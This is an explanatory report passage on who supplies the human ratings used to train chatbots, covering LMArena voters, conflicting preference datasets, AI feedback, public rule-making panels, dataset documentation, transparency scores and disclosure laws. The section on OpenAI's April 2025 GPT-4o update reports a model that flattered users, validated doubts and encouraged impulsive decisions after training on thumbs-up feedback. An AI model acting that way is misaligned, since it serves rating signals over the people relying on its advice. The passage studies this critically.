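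A rater's situation differs from a user's even when they are the same person. The returning participants were paid to chat for a few minutes and score the replies, whereas someone who asks for advice about a divorce has to live with the answer. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the versions trained on participants' ratings flattered users more and behaved more like a friend than the standard release did, and participants scored replies with those traits higher. They gave their ratings at the end of each conversation, before they could find out whether the advice was any good.

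## Users, public panels and AI feedback in place of paid raters

People who rate a chatbot while using it for their own purposes have a stake in the answer, which paid raters usually don't. Developers collect these ratings from public comparison sites and from the buttons under a chatbot's replies. They also use AI models as raters, and a few have asked samples of the public how a chatbot should behave. Each method replaces the freelancers who did the rating in 2022 with other people, and outsiders sometimes know even less about the replacements.

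### Who votes on LMArena?

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the comparison site Chatbot Arena in 2023, and it became a company, LMArena, in 2025. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The votes produce a public ranking that AI companies cite in their announcements, and the site has released some of the votes and conversations for anyone to train on.

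When the company renamed itself Arena in January 2026, it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. A few months later it had over 10 million monthly visitors and 82 million votes. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, compares taking part to democracy because "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people".

It is hard to tell who votes on Chatbot Arena. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founders expected mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers", and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) criticises the lack of information about voters' demographics and education. The public records from 2023 and 2024 identify a voter only by a scrambled code derived from a network address. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) notes that the 2025 data lack even this code, so researchers can follow a voter within one session but can't tell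 a returning voter from a new one.

The prompts give some clues about who the voters are. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 comparisons from spring and summer 2025 by topic and found that about 30% concerned programming and software. They take this as a sign that developers and AI practitioners are over-represented. Caoui used narrower categories and classed 17% of the English conversations from the same months as coding or mathematics, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Only 53% of the comparisons in Caoui's data, which also covers summer 2024, were in English, so the voters are more international than Anthropic's early raters.

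Some of the votes carry little information about anyone's preferences. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were just greetings, such as "hi there". The two replies often barely differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time.

A small group also casts a large share of the votes, as with Anthropic's paid workers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that the most active 1% of voter codes accounted for 22% of them. Codes only approximate people, since an office can share one network address and one visitor can use several.

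To test whether voters had changed, Chen and colleagues looked only at models whose versions stayed the same. Fourteen pairs of models appeared often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher in their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The rise persisted after the researchers accounted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty. But in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. Comparisons between two replies therefore seem to remain reliable over time, while a judgment that a reply is bad depends on what the voter has grown used to.

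*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters' professions also affect which models they prefer, beyond the effect of the topic. It draws on more than 100,000 comparisons from Scale AI's own comparison service. This is a company's account of its own data, but it suggests that a ranking based on programmers' votes could mislead lawyers. Researchers usually have to recruit voters to know who they are, as *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* did by paying participants £9 an hour, but recruited voters are not there because they wanted an answer.

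### Preferences that conflict between datasets

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find out what a set of ratings would teach a model without deciding in advance what to look for. The researchers applied it to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

Their method represents the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers and subtracts one reply's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four of them for a typical pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards one recurring kind of difference, such as one reply using emojis when the other doesn't. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. The researchers keep a feature only if its description also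 fits pairs that the language model hadn't seen when writing it.

The last step is to estimate how each feature affects the vote:

P(first reply wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more strongly the feature appears in the first reply than in the second, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts the total into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. This β measures the feature's effect and is unrelated to the penalty in fine-tuning. Including length matters because people often prefer longer replies, and many features would otherwise only indicate that a reply is long.

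The table shows how much some of these features changed a reply's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who judged | Feature of the reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to the site | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Visitors to the site | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
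| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Paid participants in many countries | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Paid participants in many countries | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Users voting on comments | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The most important conflict is over refusals. Anthropic's workers favoured replies that deflected unethical requests, while LMArena's voters disliked refusals more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena examples in which this feature was strongest. In these, one reply correctly refused a toxic request, but voters overwhelmingly chose the other, which often contained unsafe content.

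The two groups are different populations, but they were also asked different questions, so this doesn't have to mean that they hold different values. Anthropic asked the workers who were provoking its model to pick the more harmful reply, and the dataset treats the other one as preferred. LMArena asks visitors which reply is better, and a visitor who has just asked for something forbidden will probably find a refusal useless. The same person might well mark a refusal as less harmful for Anthropic and vote against it on LMArena.

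Developers often combine several such datasets to get more data. The proportions matter in the same way as the mix of raters within one dataset. Suppose a refusal wins 35% of comparisons in one dataset and 60% in another. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a model that initially refuses half the time, raising the second dataset's share of the combined data from 50% to 70% increases refusals from about 27% of the model's replies to about 73%. The developer may have chosen those proportions only because one dataset was bigger.

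A real model may satisfy both groups, because it can learn that different prompts call for different replies. That would work well for jokes, which Reddit's users like and Anthropic's workers don't, but badly for dangerous requests, because the model's caution would depend on whether a request was worded more like those on LMArena or those in Anthropic's data.

Movva and colleagues also tried changing the votes. A reward model they trained on LMArena's data gave its highest score to the safe answer among several 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they reversed the 1,000 votes in which the anti-refusal feature was strongest, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other abilities. Similar corrections to the votes used for ranking moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points, enough to turn an even match into about a 57% chance of winning.

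The correction replaces the voters' judgment with the researchers'. A developer who used it could no longer describe the result simply as what users prefer, even though few people would object to a model that refuses to help with crimes.

### Thumbs-up, thumbs-down and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI used its customers' reactions more directly in an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. It was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing people over giving good advice. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began removing it on 28 April.

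OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been restraining sycophancy. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the problem.

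OpenAI blamed the buttons for only part of the failure and didn't say in its account how large that part was. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had described the mistake more broadly as focusing "too much on short-term feedback". The explanation fits the later experiment with returning PRISM participants, who also rewarded flattery in their ratings.

Users also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of them, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went with the users. It later called this the wrong decision and said that interpreting feedback correctly was its own responsibility. It also promised to hold back future updates over such concerns even when user tests look good. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treats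 its customers' reactions as evidence it can overrule and doesn't give customers authority over the model.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have two weaknesses as evidence besides favoring flattery. Users give a thumbs-down, like a "both are bad" vote on LMArena, when a reply falls short of what they expect, so the same model may receive more of them as expectations rise. The ratings also reflect only the people who click the buttons. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. OpenAI has since published what users of different ages ask about, with figures for September 2026. These figures describe ChatGPT's users, and the people who click the buttons could be a very different group.

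### When a model does the rating

In AI feedback, a language model compares pairs of replies in place of a human rater. The developers write a set of principles, and the model receives a prompt, two replies and one of the principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply. Its choice goes into the preference data as a rater's would, and the rest of the training can proceed as in RLHF. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI and called the set of principles the "constitution". In that first version, the model judged only harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness.

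The method is cheap, and anyone can read the principles if the company publishes them, which is an advantage over the unexplained preferences of forty contractors. But somebody has to choose the principles, word them and decide which comes first when they conflict. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company's own staff control the text. Anthropic's staff drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service for the constitution they published in 2023, and wrote most of the much longer one that the company published in January 2026. OpenAI has a Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, which the company revises as it learns from users and the public.

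The judging model also influences the feedback, because principles leave room for interpretation. For a 2025 survey, OpenAI built a model that ranks answers according to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) points out that a Spec instruction such as "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can lead to different rankings depending on how the judge reads it. OpenAI told the ranking model simply to apply the Spec, but says the model's earlier training on data related to human preferences probably influenced the results.

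A model that judges by written principles may therefore still reflect earlier raters and the people whose writing it learned from before that. The influence of that writing is plausible because reward models built on Llama and on Gemma show lasting differences. It is unclear how strong either influence is in a commercial system. A developer could find out by giving the same principles and replies to judges built on different models and publishing how often they disagree. Rewriting the principles wouldn't remove the problem, since the judge would have to interpret the new wording too.

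### Asking the public for rules

A company could ask the public to choose the principles for its AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an attempt to do this by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited about 1,000 American adults to use Polis, an online platform for group deliberation. Participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. The researchers turned widely supported statements into a constitution and used it to train a model.

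They compared this model with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written. The public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and was about equally capable. Anthropic didn't offer this research model to customers, but later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

Because the constitution draws on widely shared statements, a question that splits the public produces no rule. The model's answer then depends on other principles and on the judge's tendencies, even though these are the questions on which the public's authority would matter most. Anthropic also decided how to use the participants' statements, and the researchers had to merge similar ones and rewrite them so that a model could apply them.

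OpenAI instead asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to judge particular answers. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies of a similar size. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. The group was diverse but not representative. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal reply, and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI wrote three of the answers, or had a model write them, to cover different opinions, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth.

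Participants agreed, on average, about 80% of the time with the model that ranks answers by the Spec. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that participants approved the Spec's rules, because they never read them. They judged answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected, and their judgments were compared with a model's interpretation of the Spec. Since OpenAI had already trained that model on human preferences, some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

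Proposed changes to address the gaps came from two methods. In one, a reasoning model searched for patterns of disagreement, drafted new wording and checked whether it brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI didn't take any of the final proposals back to the participants.

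OpenAI's internal review then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had reason not to simply follow the majority, because the company has to consider a campaign sending out a million tailored messages, while someone ranking answers to a single political request does not. But OpenAI also says that proposals were less likely to succeed when they concerned rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others. OpenAI did not agree to be bound by the public's input, so the process did not meet Coyne's condition for authority.

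### Choosing between answers that are too similar

Even a perfectly representative panel can choose only among the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, users who wanted a religious one can only pick the secular reply they mind least, so the data won't record what they wanted.

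The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, tested how common this is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four replies to each. One was the default reply from Meta's Llama. The researchers had edited the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most prompts tested two contrasts known from international surveys, between secular and traditional values, and between self-expression and economic or physical security.

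People in every country varied widely in what they chose, but the 21 language models the researchers tested did not. Almost all the models' English replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and by the researchers' measure they matched only 41% of people's preferences. Some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

The 41% figure is uncertain. Each participant made only about 14 choices that bear on the two contrasts, and the main analysis excludes those in which they picked Llama's default reply, so some of the variation between people is chance. The finding about the models is more solid. When the models wrote four replies independently, on average only 15% of sets contained at least one traditional reply. When the researchers asked for four replies that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. The models could evidently write traditional replies but seldom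 did so unless asked for diversity. Training methods also learned people's differing values much better from the varied replies than from PRISM's, although PRISM's came from 21 models.

Meta then used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in the same five countries. Meta balanced the raters by age, gender and ethnicity, but Movva and colleagues report that 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

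More varied replies created a new way to misread raters' preferences. Raters were 34 percentage points less likely to choose replies that emphasised environmental sustainability, which looks odd for such a group. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise environmental advice in general, even for users who want it.

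Meta published the dataset for anyone to use. The raters' preferences will affect a chatbot only if a developer trains on them, and that developer will also decide which countries' raters to include and how much weight to give each.

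## Documenting datasets: datasheets, audits and transparency scores

Meta's dataset comes with a record of which countries its raters live in and how Meta balanced them. Most datasets come with far less documentation. Since 2018, researchers have designed standard documents for recording where a dataset came from, and volunteers have reviewed thousands of existing datasets to recover lost information. These efforts help with a hidden population only if the resulting records show whose lives or judgments the data contain.

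### Three documents for a dataset's makers

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where manufacturers publish a sheet describing each component's characteristics and limits. A datasheet is a list of questions that a dataset's creators answer about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses it suits, and who distributes and maintains it. If the data concern people, the creators report any subgroups the data identify, such as age bands, and their sizes. They also state who collected the data, for example students or crowdworkers, and how much those people were paid.

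A datasheet would reveal many patient populations that would otherwise be hidden. For example, its section on the dataset's contents would show that 94% of the veterans in DeepMind's kidney data were men. Datasheets are less informative about raters, because a dataset's maker can answer "crowdworkers, paid $15 an hour" and leave out everything else.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes that the makers of a language dataset describe separately the speakers, whose words are in the data, and the raters, who labelled those words. For each group they give age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class, and for raters any relevant training. Bender and Friedman tried this on an existing collection of tweets that raters had checked for hate speech. They could describe a small group of expert raters in detail, including their native languages,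 but for more than 1,000 crowdworkers they knew only where the workers lived.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) covers the choices behind a pool of raters. Dataset makers explain how they worded the task, which points of view they sought or screened out, and whether the raters include members of the communities the data will affect. They also name the platform, justify the pay and describe how they turned individual ratings into final labels. Of the three documents, it comes closest to showing why a dataset contains one group's judgments and not another's. For instance, to answer the screening question accurately in 2022, OpenAI would have had to say that it favoured applicants who agreed with its staff.

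### A datasheet for invented ratings

Suppose a British housing charity wants a chatbot that advises tenants, and pays a rating company for comparisons of possible replies. A short datasheet drawing on all three documents might look like this.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who wanted the ratings, and what for? | A British housing charity, to train a chatbot for tenants |
| How many ratings and raters are there? | 12,000 comparisons by 60 people, with one rater for each comparison |
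| Where do the raters live? | 30 in Britain and 30 in the Philippines |
| How did the company pay them? | By the hour in Britain, by the comparison in the Philippines |
| How many comparisons did each group make? | 2,400 in Britain and 9,600 in the Philippines |
| What did the instructions tell raters to prefer? | Polite replies that help tenants and landlords avoid disputes |
| Whom did the company turn away? | 14 applicants who often disagreed with its staff |
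| How many raters have rented a home in Britain? | Nobody asked |

The answer about where raters live suggests an evenly balanced pool, but the raters in the Philippines made 80% of the comparisons. A reply that advises a tenant with a damp flat to complain to the local council might win 70% of comparisons in Britain and 30% in the Philippines, where raters may not know what a British council can do. If both groups made equal numbers of comparisons, the reply would win half the time. In this dataset it would win 38%, so the chatbot would learn to avoid good advice, and the instruction about avoiding disputes would push it further that way.

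A maker could complete all three standard documents without reporting how many comparisons each group made. Anthropic's 2022 surveys had the same gap. The question about renting is missing because renting isn't a standard demographic category, and only someone who had thought about the chatbot's users would ask about it.

### Tracing datasets back to their makers

Datasheets depend on dataset makers being willing to fill them in. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, documents datasets that already exist. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), covered more than 1,800 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning.

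A collection may bundle hundreds of older datasets, so the volunteers began by separating them. They looked for each dataset's original paper, website and code repository, and recorded who had made the dataset, where its text came from, which languages it contained and whether a model had written any of the text. They also recorded the licence, which sets out what others may do with the data, and compared it with the one listed on the sites where developers usually download datasets.

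The download sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and more than half of the licences they listed were wrong. The listed licence often allowed more than the dataset's makers had allowed. The volunteers cut the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30% by going back to the original sources.

A licence doesn't describe the people in a dataset, but these figures are still a bad sign for anyone trying to learn about those people. A licence is often a single line, and whoever bundles or uploads a dataset has a legal reason to copy it correctly. A paragraph about the raters' ages and instructions is longer and has no legal force, so it is probably even less likely to be kept when the dataset is repackaged.

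*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) extended the audit to nearly 4,000 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. These contained 608 languages and came from 659 organisations in 67 countries. The audit traced chains of reuse, in which one dataset draws on another. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences themselves, yet more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use.

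The data are less varied than those totals suggest. Organisations in North America and Europe produced about 93% of the text, while those in Africa and South America together produced less than 0.2% of the content in any of the three media. The number of languages has grown greatly, but by the audit's relative measures, representation of languages and regions has not improved significantly since 2013. If developers add one hour of speech in each of 100 new languages and 10,000 more hours of English, the number of languages rises, but the share of speech in languages other than English may still fall.

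The kinds of source have changed more. Universities made many of the older text datasets from curated material such as encyclopaedias and news. Since 2019, web crawls, social media and model-generated text and images have overtaken other sources, and YouTube supplies much of the speech and video. Another of the group's audits, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), examined 14,000 websites and found that many had begun to refuse crawlers. Within a year, about 28% of the most actively maintained sources in one large crawl had become off limits. Developers who respect these refusals will depend more on other sites, which have different writers.

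Tracing a dataset shows which organisation released it, but that organisation's country is a poor guide to who wrote or labelled the data. A laboratory in Seattle can publish Bengali posts labelled by raters in Kenya. Tracing Anthropic's early ratings this way shows an American company, English text and a permissive licence, but not that about 20 people on MTurk supplied most of the work. The audits can show a developer where to start asking, and sometimes whom to ask, but the answers exist only if somebody recorded them when the raters were working.

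### Health records and the people who learn to use them

Medical datasets have their own standard. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, a project involving more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen are for people who document datasets. They should explain in plain language where the records came from and why they were collected, which groups are present or missing, and how staff recorded attributes such as ethnicity, since a patient's own answer may differ from a receptionist's guess.

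The other 11 are for people who build or test models with the data. They should work out beforehand which groups the model might serve badly, check its performance for those groups and report when the data contain too few people to tell. Handing part of the job to users makes sense, because a hospital that releases its records can't foresee every model that someone will train on them.

A table of patients' characteristics would have shown the male majority in the veterans' records. It would not have revealed the fault in the care-management software, which was that it predicted cost, not that patients were missing from its data. Practice patterns are even harder to document, because a hospital may never have noticed that its doctors order tests later for women.

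People also need to know enough to ask where a dataset came from. Only six of the 36 American health-AI programmes that Giancotti and colleagues examined taught how care and record-keeping shape the data. Two more covered technical consequences, such as missing values, but not their origins. None of the seven master's degrees covered either topic. One undergraduate-style alternative at the University of Florida spends a semester on whose data developers use and how biased data lead to discriminatory algorithms.

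The teachers' backgrounds may help explain this. Of 92 named instructors, 70 came from computing, informatics or statistics and three from the social sciences or humanities. Only five programmes deliberately put clinical and technical students in the same teams or gave teams clinical mentors, even though clinicians have seen how the records are made.

Most of the programmes covered ethics, but the gap between ethics and provenance is probably smaller than it looks, because Giancotti and colleagues counted any public mention of ethics, fairness or privacy, but counted provenance only when a programme described specific content. They also relied on advertised curricula, and a lecturer may well discuss a dataset's origins without advertising it. Six programmes covered provenance under their narrowest definition and 11 under their broadest, which are both low numbers.

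### How developers score

Commercial developers rarely publish datasheets for their main models, so outsiders have tried other ways to measure how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. Each company could earn one point for each of 100 disclosures. Twelve of these concern how the company acquired its training data. Another five cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could assemble the same data themselves.

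| Company | Total (of 100) | Acquiring data (of 12) | Properties of data (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

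On average, companies earned 31% of the points for data acquisition and 15% for data properties, the lowest average for any major topic. Without IBM, the averages would be 25% and 8%. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products and may therefore ask harder questions than individual consumers do.

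The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since Wan and colleagues made many requirements stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025, and Meta stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data. The share of companies willing to write their own reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Wan and colleagues used public documents to write reports for six companies that didn't write their own, and those companies scored about half as much on average as companies that did.

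Three of the 12 points for acquiring data concern human workers: who supplied new data, what instructions they had, and their pay, location and protections. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI none of these three. The company disclosed that it trained o3 partly on information from "human trainers and researchers", but not how many there were, where they lived or what it told them to do. OpenAI's only point out of the 12 was for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

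IBM's perfect score doesn't reveal any raters either. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned the point for instructions because it had created no new human-generated data for the model. That answer is legitimate, but other people's raters can still influence such a model. A developer can use ready-made preference data, which the scoring rules treat as a public dataset, or train on text from a model that earlier raters helped to shape.

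The requirement on labour would leave much about the workers undisclosed even if every company met it. A company has to name only the countries where at least a quarter of its workers live, and doesn't have to report their ages, politics or occupations. In the survey of OpenAI's first contractors, no nationality made up a quarter of the replies. If the contractors lived in their home countries in similar proportions, OpenAI could have earned the point without naming any country. A company can also earn the point by disclosing that it doesn't know how its suppliers treat their workers, which rewards candour but gives readers no information about the raters.

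Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise in 2026 because European law now requires developers to publish summaries. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) still cited the December 2025 scores at the end of October.

### What remains unpublished about preference data

The best-documented ratings come from research projects such as PRISM and DICES, which released individual judgments with details about the people who made them. Commercial developers have not done the same. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent human preference datasets that a model developer has released are the HelpSteer series from the chip-maker NVIDIA.

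Some of this secrecy is contractual. Rating companies' standard terms often forbid customers to publish what they have bought, so a developer who wants to publish it must negotiate permission before work begins. Outsiders cannot rely on the rating companies' client lists either, since Lambert says that some companies have advertised customers they never worked with.

Developers also don't publish which ratings they discard. A typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and developers tend to discard more of the early batches, while they and the supplier are still refining the task. If the people who struggle with the first version of the instructions differ from those who do well, discarding ratings changes whose preferences remain in the data. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, so even a full description of a developer's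 human raters might cover a large part of the preference data or a small one.

Companies give several reasons for withholding information about training data. For 27 of the 100 disclosures, Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that the information was proprietary. Google argued that describing its data could help attackers plant harmful material in it. Copyright lawsuits give every developer another reason not to disclose its sources. These concerns are serious for lists of websites or books but much weaker for a table showing the number of raters in each country and their share of the work.

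### Would fuller documents help?

Orr doubts that more detailed disclosure would make companies accountable. He argues that people build datasets through improvised decisions and then describe the process as a neat series of steps, so readers can't see which choices were open to dispute. Bai and colleagues, who collected early ratings for Anthropic, admitted that they chose their select workers only after seeing who was doing most of the work. They could have left this out and truthfully reported only that the company selected skilled writers.

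Gebru and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and advised dataset makers to read the datasheet questions before collecting anything, while they can still change their plans. Singh and colleagues propose systems that record data flows as they happen, which would leave less to memory. An automatic log could record when a company deleted 900 ratings, but not that a manager had found the raters too critical, unless the manager had to enter a reason.

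Orr's other objection is that a list of contents doesn't explain why they were chosen, and without the reasons people have little to contest. He is right that reasons matter, and *CrowdWorkSheets* includes questions about many of them. But readers can often act on the contents alone. A hospital whose patients are mostly women can ask for a test on women without knowing why a model's training data were 94% male. Counts are also easier to check than motives, which a company can describe however it likes.

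Collecting personal details about raters can harm them. Only one respondent among Anthropic's select workers was Black, so colleagues could probably have matched any further details about that person to a name. Exposure could be dangerous in some countries for a rater who is gay or belongs to a persecuted religion. Publishing only totals reduces the risk, as does merging groups of fewer than, say, five people. But merging also hides the smallest groups, which may be the ones a reader most needs to find.

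Developers can disclose much without taking that risk. They can publish the instructions, the reasons for removing people and, as Shirali and colleagues' work suggests, which ratings came from the same unnamed person. The most revealing answers in the housing charity's datasheet were how many comparisons each group made and what it was instructed to prefer, and neither identifies anyone.

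## Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

Few companies volunteer details about their raters, but two laws now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The European Union requires the summary for general-purpose models and began enforcing this on 2 August 2026. Neither law requires developers to say where their raters live or who employs them.

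### What California requires

California's AB 2013 covers any generative AI system that Californians can use, free or paid, if its developer released or substantially changed it after the start of 2022. The law applies to companies of any size, including those that substantially modify someone else's model (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve topics for the summary. Five directly concern people: the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of labels, the period of collection, and whether the data include personal information or aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of consumers with the identities removed). The other seven are the data's purpose, size, copyright status, purchase or licensing, cleaning, date of first use, and any use of synthetic data.

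Even full answers on those five topics might not identify the raters. Readers would learn from a description of the labels that raters picked the better of two replies, or marked replies as safe or unsafe, but not who the raters were. Naming a dataset's source would reveal more if the source were a rating company, but a developer that commissions ratings may own them and could truthfully name itself as the source. The question about personal information needs only a yes or no, so a developer would give the same answer for the medical records of 700,000 veterans as for a short mailing list.

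The law also doesn't cover most of the medical systems that raise these problems. REACH VET's suicide-risk scores and nH Predict's predicted discharge dates aren't generated content, so neither system appears to fall under the law. The law also exempts military systems available only to a federal entity. That exemption would probably cover DARPA's triage software if the government adopted it, even though the software contains a language model.

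### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Anthropic's document is longer. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes much of it and compares it with the law. The table lists both companies' answers next to the topics that concern people.

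| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, "human trainers and researchers", synthetic data | Public internet content, third-party suppliers, data-labelling services, users who opt in, internally generated data |
| Types of data or label | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Text, images, human preference data, safety and adversarial data |
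| Personal or aggregate consumer information | Some data may include both | May include aggregate consumer information if web content or acquired datasets contain it |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing | Varies by model for public data, and continuing for the rest |

OpenAI's phrase "human trainers and researchers", which it also gave the Foundation Model Transparency Index, could describe either the forty contractors of 2022 or many thousands of freelancers. Anthropic at least lists preference data as a separate type, which shows that people's comparisons helped to train Claude, but it doesn't name the labelling services. Anthropic also explains in a privacy notice that human reviewers judge replies on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

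Johnston considers Anthropic's document the longest of its kind and in many respects the most detailed, but doubts that it meets the law's minimum. Anthropic refers readers to the report it publishes with each model for the dates of collection, but Johnston couldn't find them in the report for Claude Opus 4.7. The document gives the amount of data as "billions of tokens", where a token is a word or part of one, although Meta had used 15 trillion for a 2024 model. Johnston also ran the document through an AI-writing detector, which classed all of it as AI-generated. He suspects that nobody at Anthropic investigated the training data to write the document, though he acknowledges that an outsider can't be sure.

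Other developers have published similarly general summaries. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) divides the company's own datasets into those it commissioned and those made with synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks many developers were waiting to see what the largest companies would publish and will probably model their summaries on those examples. If so, OpenAI's few paragraphs could become the standard unless the state objects.

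AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee named California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement, and that the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance. A court case could limit how much detail the state may demand.

### xAI's constitutional challenge

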